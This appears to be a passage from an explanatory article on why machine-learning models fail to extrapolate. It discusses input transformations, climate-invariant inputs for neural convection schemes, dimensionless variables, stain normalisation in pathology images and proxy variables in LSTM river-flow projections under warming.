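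The same transformation does almost nothing for a decision tree. Taking the logarithm of x preserves the order of the training points, so the tree can split them into the same groups and still predicts a constant beyond the training range. Making the target constant would help, for example by training the tree on y/x² and multiplying its prediction by x². With a Gaussian process, a modeller can subtract a known trend and fit the remainder, so that predictions far from the data return to the trend. A feature map therefore helps extrapolation if it leaves a relationship that the model can extend correctly, such as a straight line for linear regression or a constant for a tree.

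Aguilar and colleagues tested combinations of inputs and models on a power law, a chemical reaction and planetary orbits. The table shows the errors beyond the training range. "Transformed" means the inputs suggested by the true formula.

| Experiment | Transformed inputs, linear regression | Transformed inputs, network | Raw inputs, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 3.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% |
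| Reaction kinetics | 0.0% | 16.9% | 24.4% |
| Kepler's third law | 3.8% | 60.9% | 79.0% |

The power-law data are the noisy points from y = x² described earlier, with training on x between 1 and 2 and testing between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both x and y made the relationship a straight line, but the network still failed. Its error on raw inputs suggests why. A prediction that stayed at 4 beyond x = 2 would have an error of about 90%, and one that followed the tangent at x = 2 would have an error of about 52%. The network's error was 85.1%, so it must have flattened soon after the training data ended. The network in the sine experiment had tanh units, and if this one did too, it would also level off when given log x as input.

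Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the network does not use the linear relation between the logarithms. This may apply more to tanh networks than to networks in general. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a ReLU network's predictions would continue in a straight line in log x, though perhaps with the wrong slope.

The kinetics experiment used simulated concentrations x₁ and x₂ of two substances that react with each other. The first changes at the rate F − Bx₁ − Rx₁x₂, where F is a constant inflow and B and R are the rate constants for outflow and reaction. The models were trained on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2 and tested on the rest of the range from 0 to 2. Given x₁ and the product x₁x₂ as inputs, linear regression recovered all three constants. The network with raw inputs had a lower error than the network with the product within the training range (0.5% against 1.4%), but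 a higher error beyond it. Sparse regression on raw concentrations also found the exact formula, because the polynomial terms it selects from include products. The modeller can therefore supply a missing product either as an input or through the choice of model class.

Kepler's third law makes a planet's orbital period proportional to a^1.5/M^0.5, where a is its average distance from its star and M is the star's mass. The models trained on 1,881 known planets within 0.5 astronomical units of their stars (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and predicted the periods of 481 more distant ones. Linear regression on log a and log M estimated the exponents as 1.493 for a and −0.493 for M. With raw inputs, linear regression had an error of 63.1%, so taking logarithms improved the regression more than the network. Astronomers often use this law to calculate a planet's distance from its measured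 period, which probably makes the test easier than one with independent measurements.

Even with well-chosen inputs, a flexible model sometimes extrapolates better than a rigid one. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict sin x · cos 2x from sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The target equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of the four inputs produces sin 3x, so linear regression had an error of about 82% beyond the training range. A network could multiply the inputs together and had an error of 2.5%. The periodic inputs take the same values outside the training range as inside it, so the network did not have to extrapolate beyond the input values it was trained on.

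### Building the nonlinearity into the model

Xu and colleagues extended their argument to graph neural networks, which work on nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. At each step, such a network applies a small ordinary network to each neighbour of a node and combines the results, usually by adding them. Xu and colleagues hypothesised that the whole network extrapolates well if its architecture or inputs supply the nonlinear steps, so that the small networks need to learn only linear ones.

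The shortest-path problem illustrates the idea. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from one town to every other by repeating the update

dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)]

where dₖ(u) is the shortest distance to u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the road between v and u. If the graph network combines its results by taking the minimum, the small network only has to learn the sum in brackets, which is linear. If the graph network adds its results, the small network has to compensate for the missing minimum with a nonlinear function, which it will usually continue wrongly.

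The tests included graphs with unseen structures, edge lengths and node features. Networks that took the minimum extrapolated well, while those that added did not. The results were similar for finding the largest number of edges at any node, where the useful operation is taking the maximum. The choice of operation made less difference within the training range. Good extrapolation also required varied training graphs. When the task was to find the largest number of edges, errors were higher after training on graphs such as cycles, in which every node has the same number of edges.

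In a third task, the nonlinearity went into the inputs. The network had to predict the velocities of bodies moving under gravity. Each body v accelerates body u by an amount proportional to

mᵥ(xᵥ − xᵤ)/|xᵤ − xᵥ|³

where m is mass and x is position. With masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the network extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. It did better when the researchers calculated this expression for every pair of bodies and supplied it as an additional input. The expression adds no information to the masses and positions, but it does contain the law of gravity, which is most of what the network would otherwise have had to learn.

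Nonlinearities can also be built into the activation function. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well if the training range was wide enough. Networks with z² activations extrapolated quadratic targets with two layers but failed with four, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. Networks with cosine activations were hard to train when they had more than a few inputs.

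### Saturation

Many natural responses level off, so a type of model that also levels off may extrapolate them better than one that keeps rising. *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate* (Reimers, ElGhawi et al., 2025) tested four models on simulated plant carbon uptake. The simulator multiplies six effects. The effects of leaf cover, low temperature, dry air and dry soil level off in extreme weather, but those of sunlight and carbon dioxide don't.

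Each of the four co-authors built a different model without knowing which input was which. One input, wind speed, was irrelevant. The models were a linear model, an ordinary neural network, an LSTM and an attention-based network, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input. All four trained on climate data from 1850 to the present. Their scores are normalised Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than always predicting the mean. All four scored above 0.9 in cross-validation and above 0.7 at sites on other continents, but three scored below 0.6 in a changed climate.

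Most models were about as sensitive to their inputs as the simulator would be without saturation, which suggests that they had not learned to level off. The LSTM extrapolated best, and Reimers and colleagues attribute this to its maximum output. That explanation is plausible, but an LSTM also carries information forward in time, unlike an ordinary network, and this could also help because the simulator's response can depend on several previous years. Training the same LSTM with and without a maximum output would separate the two explanations.

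The same ceiling could be harmful in a flood model, since a record storm may produce a record flow. However, the ceiling is not always low enough to matter. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM predicted the flows of Hurricane Harvey well, given suitable regularisation (a penalty on complexity during training) and choice of rain gauges. The LSTM could still have a maximum output, as long as its fitted weights put that maximum above the peak flow.

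### Does the model have to contain the true mechanism?

Rocha and colleagues make the sweeping claim, based on such results, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. By this they mean that the parts of the representation, and the operations that combine them, correspond to those of the mechanism for every admissible input. For example, a formula that squares x is equivalent to a squaring process, up to rounding, but a network that approximates the curve with many short straight pieces is not, however closely it fits the training points.

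Their best evidence is that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues |x| with almost no error, because |x| consists of two straight pieces, but the same kind of network fails on x². If too little data or poor training were the general cause of failure, we would expect trouble with both. Rocha and colleagues add that the data must reveal the relevant structure. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it cannot continue one correctly after training on three. These two requirements closely match the conditions in the lemma of Aguilar and colleagues.

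This claim is persuasive for exact prediction at any distance but much less so for useful prediction. Rocha and colleagues accept that a model can be highly accurate without meeting their criterion, and they note that a saturating network stays close to a saturating target even though it has learned nothing about the region beyond the data. To refute the criterion, they would require a fitted continuous model that matches the target exactly under a change of conditions chosen to make it fail, which is more than most practical applications need.

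Several results of Aguilar and colleagues show that approximately correct input features can be enough for extrapolation. When they gave linear regression the logarithm of a planet's distance but left the star's mass untransformed, the error on distant planets was 14.1%, compared with 3.8% with both logarithms and 63.1% with neither. They also trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth, whose stains had different colours. The probability that the network ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one was 0.754 with raw images and 0.984 after a correction based on the physics of dye absorption. Standardising each colour channel within each image, which ignores that physics, gave 0.987.

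Input features that are only approximately right may work well just beyond the training range but poorly further out. In the earlier experiment with two periodic variables, inputs with a frequency of 0.98 instead of the correct 1 gave a root-mean-square error of 0.05 one period beyond the training data, compared with 0.55 for raw inputs. But these inputs repeat every 2π/0.98 instead of every 2π, so the predictions drift by about 2% of a cycle with each further period. After about 25 periods they would be half a cycle out, and probably no better than predictions from raw inputs.

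Partly correct inputs can also be worse than untransformed ones. With four periodic variables, the error was 0.009 when all four had the correct sine and cosine inputs, 0.35 when none did, and between 0.50 and 0.60 when only one, two or three did. The target multiplies functions of all four variables together, so extrapolating wrongly in one variable can spoil the prediction even where the others are correct.

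## Can transforming the inputs keep new cases within the training range?

Sine and cosine inputs work beyond the training data because they take the same values in every period. Few natural systems repeat so exactly, but physicists can predict how some of them change. For example, the amount of water vapour that air can hold rises by a known percentage when the climate warms. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) used such knowledge in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* to choose inputs whose distributions change little as the planet warms.

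### Storms that a climate model cannot resolve

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns roughly 100 km wide and calculates average conditions at each level of each column. Storm clouds are much narrower than a column, but they carry large amounts of heat and water upwards. The model therefore needs a formula, called a parameterization, that estimates the combined effect of all the storms in a column from the column's averages. These formulas are a main source of uncertainty in climate projections. A neural network can learn a replacement for the formula from a simulation with a grid fine enough to represent individual storms.

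The networks of Beucler and colleagues receive the temperature and specific humidity (kilograms of water vapour per kilogram of air) at every level of an atmospheric column. They also receive the surface pressure, the incoming sunlight, and two flows of energy from the surface into the air. The sensible heat flux warms the air directly, while the latent heat flux is the energy carried by evaporated water. The networks predict how fast the air at each level is heated and moistened by unresolved storms, turbulence and radiation.

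The researchers simulated a reference climate and two others, one with a surface 4 K colder and one with a surface 4 K warmer. They trained the models on the cold climate and tested them on the warm one, a difference of 8 K. The main tests used an imaginary planet covered entirely by ocean.

### Replacing humidity, temperature and evaporation

Air at a given temperature and pressure can hold only a limited amount of water vapour before it saturates. According to the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, each kelvin of warming raises this limit by a fraction of about L/(RᵥT²), where T is the temperature in kelvin, L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, about 2.5 million joules, and Rᵥ is the gas constant of water vapour, 461 J/(kg K). At 280 K the fraction is about 7%, so 8 K of warming multiplies the limit by 1.07⁸, or about 1.7.

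Suppose the air at some place saturates at 12 g/kg of water vapour in the cold climate and therefore at about 20.6 g/kg in the warm one. At 80% saturation, it contains 9.6 g/kg in the cold climate and 16.5 g/kg in the warm one. The second value is higher than any this place could reach during training. Relative humidity, the ratio of the vapour present to the saturation limit, is 0.8 in both climates. It stays between 0 and 1 however warm the planet becomes, except in a few supersaturated columns.

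Dividing the vapour present by the limit works, but subtracting it from the limit does not. The difference, called the saturation deficit, grows from 2.4 to 4.1 g/kg in the same example. Beucler and colleagues tried this input and found that its distribution shifted about as much as that of specific humidity.

They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of an imaginary plume of air. The calculation takes air from near the surface and lifts it without letting it mix with its surroundings. Its moist static energy, h = Lq + cₚT + gz, stays constant on the way up, where q is specific humidity, cₚ is the heat capacity of air, g is gravity and z is height. At each level, the plume's buoyancy is the upward acceleration

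B = g(T_plume − T)/T

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air. If the plume is saturated and its temperature is close to that of its surroundings, this becomes

B ≈ g(h_plume − h_sat)/(κcₚT), with κ = 1 + L²q_sat/(RᵥcₚT²)

where q_sat is the saturation limit and h_sat is the energy that the surrounding air would have if it were saturated. Warming raises the temperatures of both the plume and its surroundings, so the difference between them changes less than either one. Buoyancy is also directly relevant to the task, since storms form where air is buoyant.

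Evaporation from the sea is roughly proportional to wind speed, air density and the saturation deficit near the surface. Warming increases the deficit and therefore the latent heat flux. Beucler and colleagues divided the flux by the latent heat of vaporization and by the deficit, which leaves a quantity that depends mainly on wind speed and air density.

To measure how far each distribution moves between two climates, they used the Hellinger distance. For probability densities p and r, it is

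√(½∫(√p − √r)² dx)

which is 0% if the densities are identical and 100% if they do not overlap. The table gives the distances between the cold and warm climates of the ocean planet.

| Raw input | Distance | Replacement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific humidity, about 4 km up | 35.1% | relative humidity | 8.2% |
| Temperature, about 1.5 km up | 64.3% | plume buoyancy | 14.7% |
| Temperature, about 14 km up | 33.5% | plume buoyancy | 42.2% |
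| Latent heat flux | 14.5% | flux divided by L and by the near-surface deficit | 9.9% |

High in the atmosphere, buoyancy shifts more than temperature. Subtracting each level's temperature from the near-surface temperature gives a smaller shift than buoyancy at 1.5 km (6.2%) but a larger one at 14 km (53.7%). This subtraction also made predictions outside the tropics considerably worse. The distances are therefore useful for screening candidate inputs, but they can't replace a test of the fitted model.

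### From a cold planet to a warm one

Beucler and colleagues ranked the candidate transformations by how well they carried over from the cold climate to the reference climate, so the warm climate was a largely independent test. The table shows mean squared errors in W² m⁻⁴ for models trained on the cold ocean planet.

| Model | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
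| Linear regression, raw inputs | 287 | 759 |
| Linear regression, transformed inputs | 294 | 671 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 168 | 422 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate in the cold climate. In the warm climate, the network with raw inputs has about five times the error of the network with transformed inputs, and nearly three times the error of linear regression on raw inputs. More training on cold data made the raw-input network worse in the warm climate, while the transformed-input network mostly kept improving there.

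Extrapolation accounts for only part of the rise in the transformed network's error from 168 to 422. Storms in the warm climate are harder for every model to predict, and even a raw network trained on warm data had an error of 362 on held-out data from that climate. The transformed network's error was about 17% higher than this, although it was trained without any warm data.

Most of the improvement came from transforming humidity. Switching to relative humidity alone reduced the error in the warm planet's tropics by a factor of five to ten. Replacing temperature alone seemed to make extrapolation worse, and it helped only after the researchers had also replaced humidity. A good transformation can look harmful while another input is still wrong, as with the partly correct periodic inputs described earlier.

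The tropics were the difficult region because the warmest columns on the warm planet have no counterpart on the cold one. The warm planet's mid-latitude columns, by contrast, can resemble the cold planet's tropical columns. For the same reason, generalizing to a colder climate is easier than generalizing to a warmer one. When Beucler and colleagues trained on the warm planet and tested on the cold one, the raw network's error was only 386, although the transformed network still did better at 199.

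One proposed reason the transformed network generalises well is that its predictions depend on more local information. According to Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, its predicted heating at a given level depends mainly on buoyancy and humidity near that level. The raw network also relies on distant levels, perhaps because their temperatures are correlated. The explanation based on local information is uncertain, since the network's gradients, another measure of influence, did not show the same local pattern.

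The transformations worked less well when the geography changed. The next table gives errors for models tested on a planet with a different surface but the same temperature offset. The regularised network used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network.

| Trained on → tested on | Raw linear regression | Raw network | Transformed network | Transformed network, regularised |
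|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet → cold planet with continents | 242 | 1,098 | 297 | 224 |
| Warm ocean planet → warm planet with continents | 507 | 1,354 | 1,241 | 567 |
| Cold planet with continents → cold ocean planet | 299 | 247 | 312 | 229 |

On the warm planet with continents, the network with transformed inputs barely beat the one with raw inputs and had more than twice the error of linear regression on raw inputs. Regularisation removed most of the excess error, but linear regression remained slightly better. In the last row, the transformation made the unregularised network worse. The researchers designed the inputs to cancel the effects of warming, which makes these results less surprising. Over dry land, for instance, evaporation also depends on soil moisture, so dividing the latent heat flux by the saturation deficit no longer isolates wind and density.

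Regularisation did not work as a substitute for transforming the inputs, either. It raised the error of the network with raw inputs from 2,167 to 3,225 when that network was trained on the cold ocean planet and tested on the warm one.

### Inside a running climate simulation

All of these tests were offline, meaning the network made predictions from saved data. In an online test, the climate model uses the predicted heating and moistening to update the atmosphere, which then supplies the network's next inputs. A small error can push the atmosphere into a state that the training data don't contain, where the next error may be larger. The network can leave its training range this way even if the climate has not changed.

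In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran 330 networks of each of nine designs online, in the climate the networks were trained on. Simulations were less likely to crash when the networks took relative humidity as an input instead of specific humidity. A lower offline error did not reliably mean better online performance. Removing dropout lowered the online error but made crashes more common. The researchers concluded that detecting real differences between designs may require about a hundred networks of each.

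*Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (Lin, Bhouri and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test, in a climate 4 K warmer than the training climate. The researchers again trained 330 networks per design. Only 4.5% of the simulations with specific humidity (about 15) ran for a full year, compared with 13% of those with relative humidity (about 43). This difference is too large to attribute to chance. Adding north–south wind, ozone and the angle of the sun to the relative-humidity design raised the share to 23%, even though these inputs increased the offline error in the warm climate. The researchers concluded that such input choices help but do not remove the need for training data from several climates.

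Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) obtained more stable simulations in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*. They trained networks to imitate an existing formula for deep convection, the tall storm clouds that produce much tropical rain, and left the rest of the climate model's physics in place. One network predicted whether deep convection was active in a column, and another predicted its effects. The system was trained on the present climate and remained stable for five years with the sea surface 4 K warmer, with either humidity input.

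With specific humidity as an input, the root-mean-square error of the average rainfall pattern rose from 0.651 mm per day in the present climate to 0.976 in the warmer one. With relative humidity, the error in the warmer climate was 0.845. If the two versions are equally accurate in the present climate, as they were offline, using relative humidity removed about 40% of the increase. It also reduced the error in the heat radiated to space from 4.98 to 3.72 W/m², but made the pattern of reflected and absorbed sunlight less accurate. The comparison used one trained system for each humidity input, so some of the difference could come from randomness in training.

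The two warm-climate tests probably had different results more because of the task than because of humidity. The networks that often crashed replaced convection, turbulence and radiation together. Germain and colleagues used networks to replace only one formula, and they warn that the model may not stay stable if networks replace other parts of it too. All three online studies left temperature and latent heat flux untransformed, so they did not test the full set of climate-invariant inputs.

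### Inputs without units

Relative humidity is useful because its distribution in the atmosphere happens to stay fairly steady. Dimensionless inputs rely on the more general fact that a physical law cannot depend on the units of measurement, as in the pendulum example. The Buckingham Pi theorem extends this argument to any number of quantities. If a law relates n quantities whose units are built from k independent base units, one can rewrite it as a relation among n − k dimensionless combinations.

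For example, the drag force F on a smooth ball depends on its diameter D, its speed v, and the density ρ and viscosity μ of the surrounding fluid:

F = f(ρ, v, D, μ)

These five quantities involve three base units, for mass, length and time, so the theorem promises a relation between two dimensionless numbers. To find it, take D as the unit of length, D/v as the unit of time and ρD³ as the unit of mass. In these units, the diameter, speed and density all equal 1, the viscosity is μ/(ρvD) and the force is F/(ρv²D²). Since the law is the same in any units,

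F/(ρv²D²) = f(1, 1, 1, μ/(ρvD))

The right-hand side varies with only one number. Its inverse, ρvD/μ, is the Reynolds number.

Suppose someone measures the drag on balls 5 to 10 cm wide moving through air at 10 to 40 m/s. The Reynolds numbers run from about 33,000 to 270,000. A 5 cm ball moving through water at 2 m/s has a Reynolds number of about 100,000, well inside this range, even though water is more than 800 times as dense as air. A model trained on the dimensionless numbers can interpolate to this case, and multiplying its output by ρv²D² gives the force in water. A model trained on the five original quantities would have to extrapolate in density, viscosity and speed.

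The theorem does not predict what happens at Reynolds numbers outside the measured range. At around 300,000, just above the highest value in this example, the flow around a smooth ball changes and the drag drops sharply. The list of quantities must also include everything that affects the drag. The dimples on a golf ball change its drag, so a model for balls with different surfaces needs the ratio of roughness to diameter as another input.

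Removing units does not by itself make an input climate-invariant. Specific humidity is already dimensionless, being a ratio of masses, yet it caused most of the raw network's trouble. Dividing every temperature by 273 K also removes the units but leaves the shift between climates just as large relative to the spread of the data. A climate-invariant input can also have units. Plume buoyancy, for example, is an acceleration. Dimensionless combinations preserve the form of a law if no relevant quantity is left out, but their distribution may still shift. Beucler and colleagues chose their inputs to limit that shift, but they had no theorem guaranteeing that the relation between inputs and target stays the same.

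*A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) suggests that dimensionless inputs and outputs may help ocean models work with new kinds of flow and new grids. It also notes that using moist static energy as an input, which researchers found by trial and error, improved robustness to warming.

### Correcting the colours of tissue images

Similar transformations can help with images, as they did for Aguilar and colleagues' tumour classifier. Pathologists commonly stain tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the exact colours differ between hospitals. The classifier's area under the curve (the ranking probability given earlier) was about 0.998 on new images from the training hospitals but 0.754 at the unseen hospital.

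Stain normalisation corrects the colours using the physics of absorption. Each additional layer of dye absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so brightness falls exponentially with the amount of dye. The negative logarithm of brightness, called the optical density, is therefore proportional to the amount. With two dyes, the optical densities of an image's red, green and blue channels are

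OD = WC

where W contains the colour of each dye and C contains the amount of each dye at every pixel. The method estimates W and C from an image, replaces W with the dye colours of a reference image, and converts the result back to brightness. The amounts of dye, which show the structure of the tissue, stay the same.

Aguilar and colleagues normalised the colours using a single training image as the reference. This reduced the distance between the unseen hospital's colours and the training colours from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the area under the curve rose to 0.984. The standard deviation of the results across five training runs also fell from 0.059 to 0.001.

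The absorption model was not essential, since standardising the colour channels of each image separately worked just as well. Applying one random colour transformation to every image gave 0.631, worse than no correction. A fixed transformation changes all hospitals' colours in the same way, so the differences between them remain. The two successful methods adjusted each image according to its own colours, which made colours more similar across hospitals. However, the test involved only one unseen hospital, and standardisation could be harmful where the overall strength of a stain helps with diagnosis.

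### Three conditions

A transformation of the inputs, z = φ(x), can turn extrapolation into interpolation only if the new values of z overlap with the training values and the relation between z and the target is stable. The transformation must also keep all the information needed for the prediction, so it must not give the same z to cases with systematically different outcomes.

Making new cases overlap with the training data partly conflicts with preserving information. An invertible transformation preserves all the information in x, so it can move a new case closer to a different training case but cannot give them the same inputs. To make their inputs identical, φ has to discard whatever distinguishes them, which is safe only if the target does not depend on it. For pendulums, the ratio L/g discards only information irrelevant to the target.

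Relative humidity alone would not have the same relationship to rainfall in every climate. At 80% relative humidity, air at 30 °C contains about three and a half times as much water vapour as air at 10 °C, so a storm can produce more rain. A network trained in a cold climate on relative humidity alone would learn that climate's average rainfall at 80%. In a warmer climate, the same input would go with more vapour and more rain, so discarding temperature would turn a covariate shift into a concept shift.

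Something similar may affect the full set of climate-invariant inputs. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) retested relative humidity and plume buoyancy offline under 4 K of warming. In the training climate, networks with raw or transformed inputs both had an R² of 0.72. In the warmer climate, the networks with raw inputs scored 0.26 and predicted too much tropical rain, while those with transformed inputs scored 0.46 and predicted too little. A third method, which learned its own inputs using unlabelled data from the warmer climate, scored 0.53, so the hand-made inputs were probably not the best possible.

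Liu and O'Gorman suggest that hand-made inputs could sacrifice important information, though their experiment does not show that this caused the missing rain. In principle, much of the information can still be recovered from the inputs. Near the surface, the plume and its surroundings differ only because the surrounding air is not saturated, so for a given pressure and relative humidity below 100%, the near-surface buoyancy determines the temperature. But a network that recovered the temperature this way would again be using a variable outside its training range. If it ignored the temperature instead, it would tend to predict rainfall typical of the colder climate, which fits the error they found.

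Transforming the target might help, as it does when the drag force is divided by ρv²D². Beucler and colleagues tried a statistical version for the ocean planet, replacing each prediction after training with the value of the same rank in the warm climate's distribution of outcomes. R² in the warm climate rose only from 0.58 to 0.62, and the method requires knowing that distribution in advance.

The relation can also change because of a variable that the inputs omit. The networks of Beucler and colleagues do not receive the carbon dioxide concentration, which affects how the air gains and loses heat by radiation. Beucler and colleagues produced their warm climate by raising the surface temperature. If the warming came with additional carbon dioxide, radiative heating would differ even between columns with identical inputs, and no transformation of those inputs could correct for the difference.

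A modeller can check whether new inputs overlap the training inputs without knowing any outcomes from the new conditions, if a simulation or early measurements supply those inputs. Beucler and colleagues compared the distributions one variable at a time because data from the target climate are often too scarce to compare them jointly. They call matching these single-variable distributions necessary but not sufficient, since humidity and buoyancy values that are each within the training range can still occur in new combinations.

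## What happens when inputs that moved together in training separate?

New combinations of familiar values are especially troublesome when two inputs always rose and fell together in training, because a model can predict the target from either one. One input may drive the target while the other is a proxy that predicts it only by moving with the driver. The proxy works as well as the driver until conditions change and the two move by different amounts.

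### Two identical columns

Suppose two inputs, a and b, are equal in every training case, and the target equals b. A linear model that predicts ua + vb fits the training data perfectly whenever u + v = 1. The correct weights are u = 0 and v = 1, but u = 1 and v = 0 fit equally well, and so do u = 3 and v = −2.

The learning method therefore determines how the weight is split between the two columns. Because the columns are identical, gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero changes them by the same amount at every step and ends with 0.5 on each. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. A regression with a slight penalty on squared weights gives nearly the same result.

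Now let a rise by 4 and b by 1. The target rises by 1, but the model predicts a rise of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. In general, if Δa and Δb are the changes in the inputs and u is the weight on the proxy,

predicted change = Δb + u(Δa − Δb)

The error is the weight on the proxy times how far the inputs have separated. The model overstates the response if the proxy moves further than the driver and understates it if the proxy moves less. For example, if the model puts a weight of 0.5 on each input and the driver rises by 1 while the proxy stays the same, the prediction rises by only 0.5.

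The difference a − b is zero throughout training, just as gravity is constant in pendulum timings from Earth. Collecting data over a wider range of a and b does not help if they remain equal.

Even the units can affect the split. If b is recorded in a unit ten times as large, its values become a tenth as large, and a accounts for about 99% of the prediction in the fit with the smallest weights. The predicted rise is then 3.97 instead of 2.5. Modellers usually standardise their inputs, which removes the effect of units, but the data do not support the resulting equal split either.

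Real inputs are rarely identical. If two inputs have correlation r, the standard error of each weight in a linear regression is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, or about three times as large at r = 0.94. Enough data can offset this increase.

If the driver b is measured imprecisely, more data cannot remove the influence of the proxy a. Suppose the recorded b contains random error, and a differs from the true b by random amounts of the same typical size. The most accurate linear prediction then weights the two inputs equally, because averaging two imperfect readings of b is better than relying on one. The weight on a is correct for the training conditions and harms predictions only when a and b separate.

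### Warming the Great Lakes

Predicting river flow is a practical example, because warm days usually have strong sunshine and high evaporation. Nobody can yet measure how rivers will flow in a much warmer climate, so Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, chose a test where hydrologists could judge in advance how large the response should be. They raised every daily temperature in historical weather records by 4 °C, left precipitation unchanged, and compared different models' predictions of river flow.

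Wi and Steinschneider studied 212 watersheds, the areas of land that drain to a given point on a river, around the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River. If precipitation stays fixed, average flow should fall as evaporation increases. How far it falls depends on potential evapotranspiration (PET), the evaporation that would occur if water were plentiful. They estimated PET in two ways.

The Hamon method is based on temperature. It makes PET proportional to

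D · e(T)/(T + 273.2)

where D is the number of daylight hours, T is the temperature in °C and e(T) is the vapour pressure at which air saturates. Warming from 10 to 14 °C raises this estimate by about 28%.

The Priestley–Taylor method starts from the energy available for evaporation. If one ignores heat flowing into the ground, as the study does, PET is proportional to

R · s/(s + γ)

where R is net radiation, s is the slope of e(T), and γ is nearly constant at about 0.066 kPa/°C. The same warming raises the fraction s/(s + γ) from about 0.55 to 0.61, or by 10%. Net radiation also rises slightly, generally by less than 5% in the study.

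Earlier research had found that temperature-based methods exaggerate water loss under warming, since warmer air does not mean stronger sunlight. In historical data, the two estimates are hard to tell apart. Wi and Steinschneider scaled them to similar long-term averages, and models trained with either one predicted past streamflow about equally well.

Each model was trained twice, once with the Hamon estimate of potential evapotranspiration (PET) and once with the Priestley–Taylor estimate. Three of the models were process-based, so they used equations chosen by hydrologists to track water through a few stores, such as soil and snow. With 4 °C of warming, the median loss of mean flow in these models was 17% to 25% with Hamon PET but only 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor PET. A plausible model should show a similar gap between the two estimates.

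An LSTM, the type of time-series network discussed earlier, however, predicted about the same water loss with either estimate of PET. Its median predicted loss with the Priestley–Taylor estimate was 20%.

The LSTM was still the better model of past flows. Its median Kling–Gupta efficiency (1 is perfect) at the 141 training sites was at least 0.88 during the training years, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for the process-based models. At 71 other sites, the LSTM scored above 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for process-based models with settings borrowed from nearby watersheds. Process-based models calibrated directly on those 71 sites did slightly better than the LSTM, which was not trained on flow records from those sites.

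### Why the better variable was not enough

The LSTM received PET every day, along with maximum and minimum temperature, sunlight, humidity, air pressure, wind and precipitation. Average temperature had a correlation of 0.94 with Hamon PET and 0.83 with Priestley–Taylor PET. Training did not require the network to base evaporation on PET rather than temperature. Wi and Steinschneider conclude that the network learned the historical correlation between temperature and water loss and extended it to the warmer climate.

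Correlation may be only part of the reason. A correlation of 0.83 would less than double the standard errors in a linear regression, and the training data contained about half a million daily flow records. However, the PET values were estimates from a formula, so temperature could have improved predictions by correcting their errors, as in the second reading of b in the example above. If so, supplying PET would not have stopped the network from using temperature, because temperature would still have improved its predictions.

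The main text of the paper does not report training the same LSTM with PET but without temperature, so the experiment does not show how much of the excess loss came from keeping temperature as an input. Even without temperature, the LSTM could have used sunlight and humidity as partial substitutes.

Removing temperature could also create a problem, because temperature determines whether precipitation falls as snow and when the snow melts. Without it, the network would probably use PET as a proxy for temperature. Networks appear to do this even when they receive both. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, a post in the newsletter earthstuff, summarizes a study of LSTMs in 672 North American watersheds. In snowy regions, the networks treated PET as a driver of snowmelt. In more than 70% of the watersheds dominated by rain, a short rise in temperature increased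 the predicted flow even without rainfall, although the networks had predicted streamflow accurately.

Process-based models can use both variables safely because their equations give each one a separate role. Temperature controls the snow, and PET limits evaporation.

Wi and Steinschneider built part of this structure into a network. They began with a mass-conserving LSTM, which divides each day's precipitation among internal stores and tracks it until it leaves, either as river flow or into a "trash cell" that represents losses such as evaporation. Although the model conserved water, it still responded incorrectly to PET because it could send any amount of its stored water to the trash cell. Its water losses under warming were similar for both PET estimates.

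The researchers then added one rule, which returns any loss above PET to the river. If h is the water in the trash cell on a given day, the river receives an extra

max(0, h − PET)

For example, if the network discards 5 mm when PET is 3 mm, 2 mm goes back into the river. A network that exaggerates the effect of temperature can therefore increase its losses only up to the new PET. With this rule, losses under warming were much smaller with Priestley–Taylor PET than with Hamon PET, and in both cases they were close to those of the process-based models.

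The rule also improved the network's estimates of actual evaporation, which none of the models had been trained to predict. Without the rule, the median Kling–Gupta efficiency was between 0.53 and 0.57. With the rule, it was close to the 0.79 to 0.80 of the two best process-based models. Some of the agreement came from a shared method, because the reference data came from a satellite-based product that uses Priestley–Taylor PET, as did the models in this comparison.

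The limit on losses does not solve the problem of proxies in general. It can prevent excessive evaporation but cannot correct a loss that is too small. It would also be wrong where people divert river water or water seeps into deep aquifers, since the total loss could then exceed PET.

### More watersheds, the same correlation

A larger and more varied dataset might help, since a network could learn from warm watersheds how cool ones will behave after warming. Wi and Steinschneider found some support for this idea in 2022. Their LSTM trained on 15 California watersheds often wrongly predicted that annual flow would rise with warming, even with unchanged precipitation. A network trained on 531 watersheds across the United States made this error less often. Adding a process-based model's output as an input to the California network sometimes corrected the error, depending on the process-based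 model.

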